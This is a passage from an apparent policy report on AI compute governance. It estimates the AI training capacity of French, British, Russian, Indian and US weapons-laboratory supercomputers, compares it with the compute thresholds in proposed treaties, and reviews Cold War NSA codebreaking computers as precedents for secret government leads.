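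EXA1 has two very different parts. The first has 12,960 general-purpose AMD processors and no accelerators. Atos (2021), which then owned Bull, reported a speed of 23.2 petaFLOP/s, which placed it 14th on the TOP500. CEA's *EXA* gives 36 petaFLOP/s, presumably the theoretical peak, and a power consumption of 6 MW. Processors of this kind are about twice as fast in 32-bit arithmetic as in 64-bit and gain little more at lower precision, so the whole partition is equivalent to about 70 H100s, while the same electricity could run about 4,000.

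The second part, EXA1-HE, does have accelerators. Eviden (2024), the Atos business that then included Bull, announced a machine of 477 nodes with a peak of 104 petaFLOP/s in double precision. The nodes use Nvidia's GH200, the chip in Los Alamos's Venado, which counts as about one H100e. The speed shows how many chips each node needs:

*104,000 teraFLOP/s ÷ 477 ≈ 218 teraFLOP/s per node*

One GH200 reaches at most 67 teraFLOP/s in double precision, so each node must have at least four. Servers of this design usually have four, which makes about 1,900 chips in total. At a maximum of 1 kilowatt each, they would draw about 2 megawatts.

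CEA now lists 180 petaFLOP/s for this partition on its website and doesn't explain the difference. If CEA added more nodes of the same kind, the machine would have between 2,700 and 3,300 chips, depending on how CEA rates each chip. If CEA only changed its method of counting, the figure of 1,900 chips is still correct.

Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example, 1,900 H100s would take about 15 days to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, and more than a year to reach the example's 3×10²⁵ FLOP.

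### Asgard, the defense ministry's AI supercomputer

By October 2024 the French Ministry of the Armed Forces had awarded HPE and the telecom company Orange the contract for Asgard, which it called the most powerful classified supercomputer dedicated to AI in Europe. Asgard is at Mont-Valérien, a military site just west of Paris. Press reports collected in the OECD's *France Inaugurates Europe's Most Powerful Military AI Supercomputer* (2025) date its inauguration to September 4, 2025, about eleven months after the contract award.

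Bertrand Rondepierre, who heads the AI agency of the French Ministry of the Armed Forces, explained the purchase of Asgard in the ministry's *Our sovereignty in terms of AI means mastering technologies*. He said his engineers work with sensitive data and France had no computer this powerful that could handle information classified as secret. The ministry's notice to journalists, *Déplacement de Catherine Vautrin, ministre des Armées et des Anciens combattants* (2026), confirms that Asgard can train AI models on the ministry's classified data.

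The size of those models is unclear. Army Recognition's *U.S. faces competition in military AI race from French Asgard* describes uses that include recognizing targets in images, detecting drones by sound and identifying radio transmitters. Models for such tasks are usually far smaller than a leading language model. For language models, the ministry has turned to the French company Mistral AI. LeMagIT's *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI* (2026) reports that the ministry's agreement with Mistral also covers CEA, and that Mistral will customize its models with military data, which takes far less computing than pretraining.

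Army Recognition also describes the hardware as a dense cluster of accelerators on a fast network, suited to training runs of several weeks. That description would fit almost any AI supercomputer, and the article gives no chip count, speed or power.

The budget sets a very loose upper limit on Asgard's size. France planned to spend more than €2 billion on defense AI by 2030, according to a National Assembly hearing in January 2025, and Asgard is one of several large projects within that total. For comparison, the British government put £225 million into the civilian Isambard-AI, which was to have more than 5,000 GH200 chips, according to HPE's *UK Government invests £225m to create UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* (2023). That is about £45,000 per chip, including everything around it. At the same price, €2 billion would buy roughly 38,000 chips, and a tenth of the money would buy 3,800.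 Newer chips would give more computing for the money, while a secure site would add to the cost. A figure in the low thousands of H100e seems more likely than one in the tens of thousands, but this is a guess based on the budget.

Asgard may also have civilian users. C4ISRNET's *France preps Europe's fastest classified supercomputer for defense AI* (2024) reports that Sébastien Lecornu, then the armed forces minister, said in June 2024 that the ministry would share Asgard's capacity with civilian applications, following a model that the atomic energy commission used in the 1960s. Sharing would make the machine's workload harder to describe in a declaration, because the same chips could run a company's training job and then the army's.

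The choice of supplier caused an argument in France, where a member of the National Assembly asked Lecornu in October 2024 whether choosing a mostly American bid over one from Atos would damage French sovereignty. (ITPro's *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract* reports that the state took over Bull in March 2026.) An American supplier could help a Verifier, since its sales records would provide a second source on how many chips France bought. A French builder would not change this much, because Bull's EXA1 also uses AMD and Nvidia chips.

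### Britain

The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), whose main sites are at Aldermaston and Burghfield in Berkshire, makes Britain's nuclear warheads. The Ministry of Defence has owned AWE since July 2021. Britain last tested a nuclear weapon in 1991, so AWE has to rely on simulation for both the existing stockpile and Astraea, the replacement it is developing for the Trident warhead.

In November 2019, Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) chose a Cray supercomputer named Vulcan, expected to run at more than 7 petaFLOP/s, according to HPCwire's *U.K.'s AWE Selects Cray Shasta with AMD CPUs* (2019). Data Center Dynamics' *UK's Atomic Weapons Establishment to deploy Shasta supercomputer* identifies the processor as AMD's Epyc 7542, a general-purpose chip. AWE had installed an IBM machine only two years earlier.

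By the same method as for EXA1's first partition, 7 petaFLOP/s in double precision is about 14 in single precision, roughly the speed of 14 H100s. On these figures, Isambard-AI, a British university's supercomputer, has more than 300 times the AI capacity of Britain's weapons laboratory.

These figures are old, however. AWE compared bids on their cost over five years, which suggests it expected to replace Vulcan in the mid-2020s. A successor could easily have accelerators, since most new scientific machines of this class do, and even a few cabinets of them would provide more AI training capacity than all of Vulcan.

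### Russia

The All-Russian Research Institute of Experimental Physics in Sarov, a closed city east of Moscow, designed the first Soviet atomic bomb. It now belongs to the state nuclear company Rosatom and is the best-known user of supercomputers in Russia's weapons program. Its largest machine is usually put at one petaFLOP/s, a speed it reached in 2011. If that machine used ordinary processors, it would match about two H100s.

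In 2018, the authorities arrested several Sarov engineers for trying to mine cryptocurrency on the institute's computers without permission. Security staff reportedly noticed when someone tried to connect an isolated computer to the internet. A training run approved by the institute would not need an internet connection, and the security staff would have no reason to report it.

More recent public material is about demand and education rather than machines, and none of the sources cited here gives the size of a machine at Sarov. Grebennikov's slides for a 2025 Russian supercomputing conference list government decisions on computer simulation for the arms industry, including an August 2024 letter from the defense minister on digital design. Atommedia's *В НЦФМ прошла III всероссийская школа «Центр исследования архитектур суперкомпьютеров»* (2025) describes a summer 2025 school where Sarov's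 National Center for Physics and Mathematics taught more than 50 students and young specialists about supercomputer architecture. In March 2026, the government approved a national plan for supercomputer infrastructure. Its main aims, according to Interfax's *Russian govt approves roadmap for developing supercomputer infrastructure* (2026), are common requirements for computing centers and a strategy for the network that connects universities and research organizations.

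Limited chip supply is the main reason to expect Russia's weapons-program computing capacity to be small. The United States put the nuclear weapons institute at Sarov on its Entity List in 1997, and the following year IBM's Russian subsidiary pleaded guilty to selling computers to it without a license. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the restrictions widened from particular institutes to the whole country. Nvidia and AMD stopped selling there, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped making Russian-designed processors. Russia's own chip factories are roughly two decades behind and can't produce anything comparable to Nvidia's H100.

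Advanced chips still reach Russia through middlemen. In *Performance of Govorun Supercomputer for AI tasks increased by more than third* (2025), the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), a civilian laboratory in Dubna, announced two new servers with eight H100s each. Those sixteen chips raised the performance of the institute's main supercomputer by more than a third, which suggests how scarce such chips are there. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had exported 1,111 high-end Dell servers to Russia in five months. If each held eight accelerators, that would be nearly 9,000 chips.

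Nothing public connects those servers to Sarov, and commercial buyers in Russia want them as well. But one such shipment would be larger than all the documented weapons-program machines in the four countries combined. Sanctions make a very large Russian cluster unlikely, but they don't rule out one of several thousand chips. They also make Russian capacity harder to count, because smuggled chips disappear from the suppliers' records.

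### India

India's weapons designers work at the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre (BARC) in Mumbai, which also does civilian nuclear research. Its supercomputers came about because of export controls. In the 1980s India tried to buy a Cray X-MP for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. American officials worried that the machine would help India design nuclear weapons or missiles, and allowed only a less powerful model for weather forecasting.

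India responded to export controls by building its own supercomputers. In 1988 the government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, which produced the PARAM 8000 in 1991. The Bhabha Atomic Research Centre (BARC) began its Anupam series at about the same time, linking commercial processors that were each too weak to fall under the controls. This worked because many simulations can be split into parts that separate processors calculate in parallel. The United States added BARC to its Entity List after India's nuclear tests in 1998 and removed it only in January 2025.

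India has published speeds for several of the Anupam machines. Anupam-Atulya, one of the later ones, dates from the late 2010s and sustained roughly 1.3 petaFLOP/s. It would count as three or four H100e if it used only ordinary processors, or about 30 if all its speed came from Nvidia's V100, the leading accelerator of the time. Either way it is tiny by current standards, although BARC may have built or bought something larger since.

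The end of the Entity List restriction makes a larger purchase easier. India also has many more chips outside the weapons program. By 2025, a government scheme to give companies and researchers cheap access to AI hardware had signed up more than 30,000 GPUs, nearly all in commercial data centers. A weapons laboratory might rent time on these chips, as one might on Sugon's cluster in China, if it could keep its data secret.

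### Small totals and many exemptions

France publishes the most about its weapons laboratory's hardware, and it is the only one of the four countries whose documented weapons machine has modern AI accelerators. Britain and India have released enough to estimate the capacity of particular older machines, and Russia has released the least. None of the documented machines is close to commercial scale, and together they would have about 0.3 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. Civilian government science is also moving further ahead of them. The Solstice system planned for Argonne National Laboratory will have 100,000 Blackwell chips, according to the University of Chicago's *Department of Energy announces partnership with Argonne, NVIDIA and Oracle*. That is about 250,000 H100e, more than 70 times the four countries' documented total.

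An agreement that applied only to clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips could therefore leave these sites out, but one with the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100e would have to account for them. EXA1-HE would be more than a hundred times over that limit, and Asgard surely exceeds it too. Vulcan, as AWE described it in 2019, would fall just below the limit, so Britain would have an incentive to claim that AWE still had nothing larger, and other parties would want proof.

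Each country could give a reason to refuse inspections. France could cite its armed forces ministry's June 2026 decision to designate military AI an essential security interest. The designation calls for complete protection from design to deployment, according to the ministry statement reposted in AASSDN's *L'IA de défense désignée comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité*. Britain's warhead work uses secrets that the United States shares under a 1958 agreement, so Washington might object to inspections at Aldermaston even if London accepted them. Russia would have to explain how it obtained any accelerators it declared. India might be reluctant to accept stricter oversight of BARC than the older nuclear powers accept at their own laboratories.

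These demands would reinforce one another. If France won an exemption for Asgard, the United States and China could ask for the same treatment for classified AI machines that might be far larger. The wording of an exemption would matter more than current chip counts. An exemption for physics simulation would cover EXA1 but not Asgard, and an exemption for a named site would let its owner fill the site with new accelerators later. Negotiators could instead exempt a fixed amount of capacity, perhaps 5,000 H100e per country, which would probably cover everything documented here. France would then have to disclose roughly how large Asgard is to show that it fits within the allowance.

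## Whether a weapons-lab supercomputer could train a frontier model

El Capitan could in theory match GPT-4's training computation in two to five weeks and Grok 4's in one to two and a half years. These estimates assume that Livermore gives the whole machine to a single job, and that a computer designed for physics can train a language model about as efficiently as a commercial cluster. They are also for training a model from scratch, though a state could often adapt an existing one with far less computation.

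### El Capitan's capacity in 90 days

At LLNL's listed 16-bit peak of 18.2 exaFLOP/s and 35 percent utilization, 90 days of training comes to:

*1.82×10¹⁹ × 0.35 × 7.8×10⁶ ≈ 5×10²⁵ FLOP*

AMD's chip rating, which implies a peak of 45.2 exaFLOP/s, raises the total to about 1.2×10²⁶ FLOP.

A test at the weapons laboratories favors the higher figure. Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *From Pilots to Production*, compared nodes of El Capitan's MI300A chips with nodes of H100s on the same job, training an 8-billion-parameter model in 8-bit arithmetic. The AMD nodes kept up with the H100 nodes and slightly beat them in the larger tests, which used up to 32 nodes. If LLNL's speed were right, each AMD chip would be only 40 percent as fast as an H100 and would probably have fallen behind. (This assumes that the H100 nodes had at least four chips each, as El Capitan's do.)

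The table shows total training compute, in units of 10²⁵ FLOP, for different levels of utilization and lengths of training run. The first figure in each range uses LLNL's listed speed, and the second uses AMD's rating. In the same units, estimated training compute is 2 for GPT-4 and 50 for Grok 4.

| Utilization | 30 days | 90 days | 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.9–2.3 | 2.8–7.0 | 12–28 |
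| 35% | 1.7–4.1 | 5.0–12 | 20–50 |
| 50% | 2.4–5.9 | 7.1–18 | 29–71 |

Training in 8-bit arithmetic could double the upper figures. Even so, El Capitan is well behind the commercial frontier of late 2026. Colossus 2 could do roughly 25 to 60 times as much computation in 90 days under similar assumptions.

A given amount of computation can train a more capable model now than it could in 2023. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms. At that rate, a training run in 2026 would achieve about as much as one 27 times its size in 2023. A laboratory would get that benefit only if its staff knew the best current methods, some of which companies keep secret.

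### What government supercomputers have trained

In an early Oak Ridge test on Frontier, Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues measured training speed for models with 22 billion, 175 billion and 1 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but did not train them to completion. *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the runs reached 38, 36 and 32 percent of the chips' peak speed, respectively. The largest test used 1,536 MI250X chips, about 4 percent of the machine. The paper lists these as 3,072 GPUs because it counts each half of a chip as one GPU.

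They estimated that training the largest model on 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) would take 1.2×10²⁶ FLOP. Those 1,536 chips would have needed about 20 years, while El Capitan could do it in 90 days if AMD's rating is right.

The models that researchers have finished on public machines are much smaller. Each run's size in the table is an estimate, calculated as six operations per parameter per token. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the estimate includes only those parameters.

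| Machine | Model | Tokens | Chips | Training FLOP | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alps, Switzerland | Apertus, 70 billion parameters | About 15 trillion | Up to 4,096 GH200 | 6×10²⁴ | 2025 |
| Jean Zay, France | Lucie, 7 billion | 2.3 trillion | H100s, number varies | 1×10²³ | 2024–2025 |
| Aurora, United States | Mula, 7 billion (1.3 billion active) | 4 trillion | 1,536 Intel GPUs | 3×10²² | 2026 |
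| Aurora, United States | Mula, 220 billion (10 billion active) | 100 billion | 1,536 Intel GPUs | 6×10²¹ | 2026 |

The Apertus training run on Alps is the best guide to what El Capitan could do, because Alps also has four chips per node and the same HPE network. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) reports that the main run lasted about three months and used more than 6 million GPU-hours, which implies utilization of just under 30 percent. El Capitan could repeat the run in 5 to 11 days at 35 percent utilization.

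Argonne National Laboratory began the AuroraGPT project in 2023, aiming for a trillion-parameter model for science. Its Aurora computer is close enough in size to El Capitan for comparison. According to *AERIS* (2025), a paper on a weather model, Aurora has 10,624 nodes with six GPUs per node, and each GPU is rated at 458 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. The total is 29 exaFLOP/s, which is between the two figures for El Capitan.

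The best-documented language-model runs on Aurora used a small part of it. Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora*, describe the Mula models, which they trained at Intel. They stopped the 220-billion-parameter model early because they only wanted to test the method. In a test on 6,144 GPUs, a tenth of the machine, each GPU kept about 90 percent of the speed it had in a run on 192. The work therefore spreads well over many chips, but the 90 percent figure doesn't measure utilization, because the smaller run may itself have been slow.

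Utilization can be much lower than 35 percent. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) puts Lucie's training at 574,564 H100-hours, which implies about 5 percent utilization, though that total may include tests and restarts. LineShine reached 15.7 percent. A weapons laboratory could probably reach 35 percent with practice, but the 20 percent row is a safer guide to its first large run.

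### Language models at the weapons laboratories

The American weapons laboratories already train language models on El Capitan. Kotevska and colleagues describe a joint project in which Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore each train a copy of the same model on their own data. The laboratories send the updated parameters to a central server, which averages them and returns the result for the next round, so the data never leaves its laboratory. In unclassified trials, the laboratories continued training Meta's Llama 3 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, on recent scientific papers. They then moved the software to El Capitan and other classified machines and trained models on proprietary data.

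An NNSA official said in Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025) that the agency would need "an enduring capability to train, and consistently retrain, AI models" on classified data. But the published speed tests used at most 32 nodes, or 0.3 percent of El Capitan, and the laboratories have not published the size of their classified runs.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, another defense laboratory, has trained a small model from scratch. Its computing center serves users at several security levels. The model has 350 million parameters and was built to analyze binary code, the form of a program that a computer runs. *Scaling Performance of Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that the work took 256 H100s. Specialized models like this can be useful to a security agency even when their training compute is far below a threshold.

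Computers that are far apart can also train a model together by averaging parameters. Kotevska and colleagues report fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model across four Energy Department supercomputers, using more than 1,700 GPUs. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes pretraining a 0.6-billion-parameter model across Frontier and two European machines. These models are much smaller than frontier-scale models, and the usual software makes every site wait for the slowest one. On shared machines, a job can spend longer in the queue than in training. A government could avoid the queues by reserving its own machines, but a frontier-scale model would be far harder to transfer between sites.

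### What the formula leaves out

El Capitan has plenty of memory for training a frontier model, with roughly 6,000 terabytes across its chips. Vooturi and colleagues explain that training usually takes at least 16 bytes per parameter, because the software has to store each parameter, the latest correction to it and a running record of earlier corrections. A trillion-parameter model therefore needs about 16 terabytes, plus space for intermediate results.

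No single chip can hold a frontier model, so engineers divide the work in three ways at once. They split each layer's arithmetic among chips in the same node, which constantly exchange results. They assign successive groups of layers to different nodes, which pass data along in sequence. They also run many copies of this whole arrangement on different text and combine the corrections from each.

Splitting a training run across many chips requires fast links between them. Each El Capitan node can send 100 gigabytes per second, or 25 per chip, about half the per-chip rate of Nvidia's standard H100 server. Alps trained Apertus over the same kind of network, so the slower links don't rule out training, but El Capitan has eleven times as many chips as that run used. Adding chips usually means processing more text between updates to the model, and past a certain point the extra text does little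 to improve each update.

Most AI software is written for Nvidia chips. To use Frontier in 2023, Dash and colleagues had to translate Nvidia-specific code into AMD's equivalent and turn off features that compiled code during a run. AMD's software has since improved. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes training a model on 12 trillion tokens with the MI300X, a close relative of El Capitan's chip, and concludes that the hardware is ready for frontier-scale training. However, the model was small, and the cluster used a different network from El Capitan's.

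Training on less common chips takes more software work. Vooturi and colleagues wrote their own training library for Aurora's Intel GPUs, and faster code for one part of the model sped up training by up to 1.7 times. Older chips can also make training harder. *RedPajama* (2024) describes training models on Oak Ridge's Summit, whose 2017-era chips lacked the 16-bit number format that developers now rely on to keep training stable.

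One broken chip can stop a training run that uses thousands. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s. At the same rate per chip, a run on all of El Capitan would stop about 22 times a day. Engineers regularly save the model's state so they can restart from the last good copy, and Meta still got useful work from its chips more than 90 percent of the time. The Alps team had trouble with graphics drivers, the network and shared storage, and the speed of its early runs varied widely.

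The processed training text for Apertus took up only 63 terabytes, so a laboratory could easily carry it into a secure building. Collecting the text is more conspicuous. Coles and colleagues report that web crawling from the Swiss center set off alarms at internet providers because it looked like an attack. A laboratory could avoid this by downloading public collections, though these would lack the private data that companies buy or produce.

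The paper on Apertus lists authors from the Swiss computing center, two universities, Nvidia and HPE. The center's engineers had to write custom GPU code for an unusual part of the model. A secret run would need people with the same range of skills who also hold security clearances. The weapons laboratories have many cleared computing specialists, but few people anywhere have trained a frontier model.

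A 90-day training run on all of El Capitan would take a quarter of the machine's year away from weapons work. Weapons designers would certainly notice, but they have clearances and might say nothing to outsiders. Matching GPT-4's training computation would take 4 to 10 percent of the year. Training Lucie took a similar share, about 5 percent, of the yearly time on Jean Zay's H100s. The laboratory could also run a job larger than GPT-4's on a quarter of the chips for a year, which would delay other work without stopping it.

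### Adapting and running existing models

The calculation so far covers pretraining. A state that has already downloaded a capable model or got one from a company can improve it with much less computing.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of classified documents takes about 4×10²⁰ FLOP, or three to seven hours on 32 of El Capitan's nodes at 35 percent utilization. This could teach the model about weapons design but would probably not make it much better at general reasoning.

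Reinforcement learning can improve a model's reasoning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. DeepSeek reported using about 147,000 H800 GPU-hours to turn its V3 model into the reasoning model R1. All of El Capitan could supply the equivalent computing in three to eight hours, and a cluster of 1,000 H100s could supply it in six days. Much of the work is generating answers, which separate groups of chips can do with little communication, so this kind of training also suits machines with slower networks.

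But leading companies now use far more computation for post-training. xAI indicated that reinforcement learning took about as much computation as pretraining for Grok 4. Half of Grok 4's estimated training computation is 2.5×10²⁶ FLOP, at least twice what El Capitan could do in 90 days at 35 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic. A weapons laboratory could adapt a good model with little computation, but it couldn't easily repeat all of a company's post-training.

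Running many copies of a model may be the easiest use. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ExaServe*, ran 3,072 copies of an 8-billion-parameter model on 256 of Aurora's nodes, about 2 percent of the machine. Together they handled 3.8 million tokens per second, counting both questions and answers. Starting the copies took about half an hour, and the team had to change settings that made the control software shut down healthy parts of the system. The same 256 nodes could instead run 128 copies of a 405-billion-parameter model.

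Each copy of the larger model needs about 760 gibibytes (a gibibyte is slightly more than a gigabyte), which would fit on two El Capitan nodes. Based on memory alone, the whole machine could hold 5,760 copies, each handling several requests at once. The copies could write software, look for security flaws or produce training data for another model, none of which would count as pretraining.

### Which proposed limits El Capitan would exceed

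Whether El Capitan could break an agreement depends heavily on the agreement's threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, four of which set numerical limits. One is Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. The others are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, all from 2025. The last column assumes 16-bit training on the whole machine at 35 percent utilization.

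| Proposal | Rule | Threshold | When El Capitan would exceed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Oversight of training | 10²² FLOP | 11–26 minutes |
| Scher and colleagues | Ban on post-training | 10²³ FLOP | 2–4 hours |
| Scher and colleagues | Ban on training | 10²⁴ FLOP | 18–44 hours |
| Scher and colleagues | Monitoring of clusters | 16 H100e | Already does |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Ban on training | 10²⁵ FLOP | 7–18 days |
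| Miotti and colleagues | License for training | 10²⁵ FLOP | 7–18 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | Ban on training | 10²⁷ FLOP | 2–5 years |
| Miotti and colleagues | License for clusters | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | Already does |
| Miotti and colleagues | Ban on clusters | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | Already does |
| Aguirre | License for training | 10²⁵ FLOP | 7–18 days |
| Aguirre | Ban on training | 10²⁷ FLOP | 2–5 years |
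| Aguirre | License for clusters | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | Already does |
| Aguirre | Ban on clusters | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Never, at its present size |

Under a strict compute limit, a Verifier would have almost no time to react. El Capitan could exceed Scher and colleagues' training limit over a weekend, and monthly inspectors would miss it unless they could check records of past jobs. A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP would be much easier to check, because El Capitan would need at least two years to break it alone, or about one year with 8-bit training. The main concern would then be whether the machine was contributing to a larger run spread over several sites.

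Limits on computing speed need to specify the arithmetic precision. El Capitan's peak is about 2.8×10¹⁸ FLOP/s in double precision, 1.8 to 4.5×10¹⁹ in 16-bit and 9×10¹⁹ in 8-bit. A ban on machines above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would allow El Capitan if the limit were defined in double precision but prohibit it if the limit were defined in 16-bit, so a country with a weapons laboratory would have a strong interest in how negotiators wrote the definition.

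Only some of the proposals cover models that already exist. Scher and colleagues would cap post-training at 10²³ FLOP, close to what DeepSeek probably used for R1. Miotti and colleagues would require a license for changes that make a model more capable, regardless of how much computation they use. An agreement that counted only pretraining would let a laboratory improve a downloaded model as much as it liked.

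Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that agreements may eventually have to cover post-training and inference. Among other measures, they suggest limiting the links between groups of chips, perhaps 128 to a group, so that each group can run a model but the groups can't efficiently train one together. This could work in a commercial data center that only runs models for customers. It would be hard to impose on El Capitan, because a large weapons simulation also needs fast links between thousands of chips.

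## Cold War codebreaking computers and the precedent of a secret lead

El Capitan is well behind the commercial frontier, but governments have secretly been ahead of industry before. The best-documented cases come from codebreaking. The codebreaking agencies' known leads in general-purpose computers lasted about two years at most, but their leads in special-purpose machines and in mathematics could last longer.

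There were three kinds of lead. A lead in special-purpose hardware means owning a machine that does one task far better than anything on sale. A lead in quantity means owning more ordinary computers than anyone else. A lead in ideas means knowing a method that outsiders haven't discovered, which may run on computers anyone can buy.

Most of the evidence comes from NSA's own historians and former staff, and it leaves out what may have been the largest leads. Samuel Snyder, who worked for the agency and its predecessors from 1936 to 1964, wrote the main accounts of its general-purpose computers. Burke (2002) explains in *It Wasn't All Magic* that Snyder couldn't describe NSA's dozens of special-purpose machines because their designs would have revealed its methods and targets. Burke, an outside historian with a security clearance, finished his history in 1994. NSA released it in May 2013, nine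 months after somebody requested it, and it had only a handful of readers until that June, according to Salon (2013).

| Machine or project | Start | Cost | Lead over machines elsewhere | What the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy Bombes | 1943 | — | No civilian equivalent | Secret until the 1970s |
| Colossus | 1944 | — | About two years | Secret until the 1970s |
| Atlas | 1950 | $950,000 | A few months at most | Design on sale, use secret |
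| Lightning | 1957 | $25 million | Little, because contractors published | Results published at the time |
| Harvest | 1962 | — | Large for comparing text, small for arithmetic | Design published in 1962 |
| Cray-1 | 1976 | $8.9 million for a civilian buyer | About a year | Model on open sale |
| Thinking Machines CM-5 | Early 1990s | $25 million | None | On the TOP500 list in 1993 |

### The wartime machines

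The Bombes were electromechanical machines for attacking Enigma, a German cipher machine. Codebreakers guessed a phrase in a message, and a Bombe ran through the possible settings until it found one consistent with the guess. Britain had the first in 1940. The National Cash Register Company later built more than 100 in Ohio for the US Navy.

Colossus was electronic and much closer to a modern computer. Britain built it to attack the Lorenz machine, which enciphered the German high command's teleprinter messages. Boone and Hearn (2015), in *Cryptology's Role in the Early Development of Computer Capabilities*, describe how Tommy Flowers, a telephone engineer, overcame his managers' doubts about vacuum tubes. He knew from telephone equipment that tubes lasted well if nobody moved them or switched them off. The first Colossus began work in January 1944. It read 5,000 characters a second from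 paper tape and cut the time to process a message from weeks to hours. Britain had ten by the end of the war.

The University of Pennsylvania finished ENIAC, the first large electronic computer known to the public, in February 1946. Colossus was therefore about two years ahead, although useful only for codebreaking. Britain kept the program classified until the 1970s, long after that lead had ended. It destroyed eight of the machines soon after the war and the last two in the 1960s.

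The American codebreakers started from further back. Burke recounts in *An Introduction to a Historic Computer Document* that their main prewar electronic device, a 1938 comparator, was unreliable. By the time Japan surrendered, they were building machines with twice as many tubes as Colossus, according to a passage quoted in ETHW's *The Navy Codebreakers and Their Digital Computers*. These machines still weren't general-purpose computers. Burke argues that the Navy's codebreakers might have invented one if wartime emergencies hadn't taken up all their time.

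### Atlas

The idea for the agencies' first general-purpose computer came from lectures on computer design that the University of Pennsylvania gave to people from 20 organizations in the summer of 1946. The Navy sent James Pendergrass, a mathematician who had worked with the British codebreakers. Until then the Navy had usually built a new machine for each problem, and sometimes the problem had disappeared by the time the machine was ready. Pendergrass saw that one programmable computer could work on many problems.

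The Navy gave the job to Engineering Research Associates (ERA), a company that former naval codebreakers had helped found. ERA borrowed much of the logic from unclassified projects at Princeton and MIT. It delivered Atlas on December 8, 1950, at a cost of about $950,000, according to Snyder's *History of NSA General-Purpose Electronic Digital Computers* (1964). Atlas had about 2,700 tubes and stored its data on a magnetic drum.

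Atlas was one of the first computers in the country, but others were already running or soon followed. The National Bureau of Standards had a working computer several months earlier. The Census Bureau accepted the first UNIVAC, a commercial machine, in March 1951. UNIVAC could handle large amounts of data on magnetic tape, which Atlas couldn't. ERA offered a version of Atlas for sale, though it built only one.

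Atlas, like El Capitan today, was a known machine with a secret workload. Benson quotes a product list that names the Atlas computers but gives their application as classified. According to Kent Sieg's internal NSA history, one of their main jobs was trying to break Soviet spy messages from the Second World War.

### Lightning and Harvest

Project Lightning was NSA's most ambitious attempt to get ahead of industry. *Influence of U.S. Cryptologic Organizations on the Digital Computer Industry* (Snyder, 1977) traces it to a cocktail party in July 1956, where the agency's director reportedly shouted, "Build me a thousand megacycle machine! I'll get the money!" He got $25 million for five years, close to $300 million in today's money. The project aimed to develop circuits that would help make NSA's equipment a thousand times as powerful. Sieg's NSA history links Lightning to a secret plan for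 breaking Soviet ciphers, after a government study called for an effort on the scale of the atomic bomb project.

Most of the science was open, even though its purpose was secret. The contractors and their partners published more than 160 journal articles and applied for 320 patents. Lightning produced some useful parts, including a fast diode for NSA's next large computer, but it also backed technologies that industry mostly did not adopt, such as superconducting circuits. Commercial computers in the following years relied mainly on transistors and integrated circuits, which were easier to mass-produce.

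Harvest, which IBM built for NSA, is the strongest documented case of a postwar lead. IBM had spent heavily designing a very fast computer called Stretch and was short of money to build it. In 1955 it offered NSA one for $3.5 million. NSA refused because the design didn't suit codebreaking well enough, and instead spent about $2 million on three IBM studies. These led to Harvest, a Stretch with an extra processor.

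That processor took two streams of characters from memory, compared or combined them, and sent back a single stream of results. Codebreakers needed this because they often slid one intercepted message along another and counted how often the characters matched. An ordinary computer would take many separate instructions for the same work. NSA's evaluators estimated in 1957 that Harvest would do most of their test jobs 100 to 200 times faster than existing equipment. Its automated tape library held more than 50 billion characters, which Boone and Hearn consider the largest electronic store of its time.

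Those speed estimates were made before Harvest was built. Snyder reports that the machine arrived in early 1962, about 15 months late and 32 percent over its original cost estimate. It was also slower than planned and hard to use. NSA still kept it for 14 years, and Snyder claims that it did jobs no other computer could have done. He doesn't compare it with the computers of the 1970s, so it is unclear when the lead ended.

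Harvest had little or no lead in ordinary arithmetic, since Los Alamos had received a Stretch in 1961. Harvest's design was not secret either, as IBM's engineers devoted a chapter to it in a 1962 book.

### Ordinary computers in large numbers

By 1968 NSA had more than 100 computers covering five acres. Sieg's NSA history calls this the largest collection of advanced computers in the United States, and probably in the world. Many were standard commercial models from companies such as IBM and Univac. American companies and agencies together had tens of thousands of computers by then, so NSA was ahead of any other single user but not of the country as a whole.

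NSA was also an early buyer of supercomputers, but rarely the only one. Los Alamos received the first Cray-1 in 1976 for a six-month trial, and NSA got one the same year. About a year later, in July 1977, the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), a civilian laboratory that studies weather, paid $8.86 million for its own. NCAR's *CRI Cray-1A S/N 3* describes the center as Cray's "first official customer", while Sieg credits NSA with buying the first machine.

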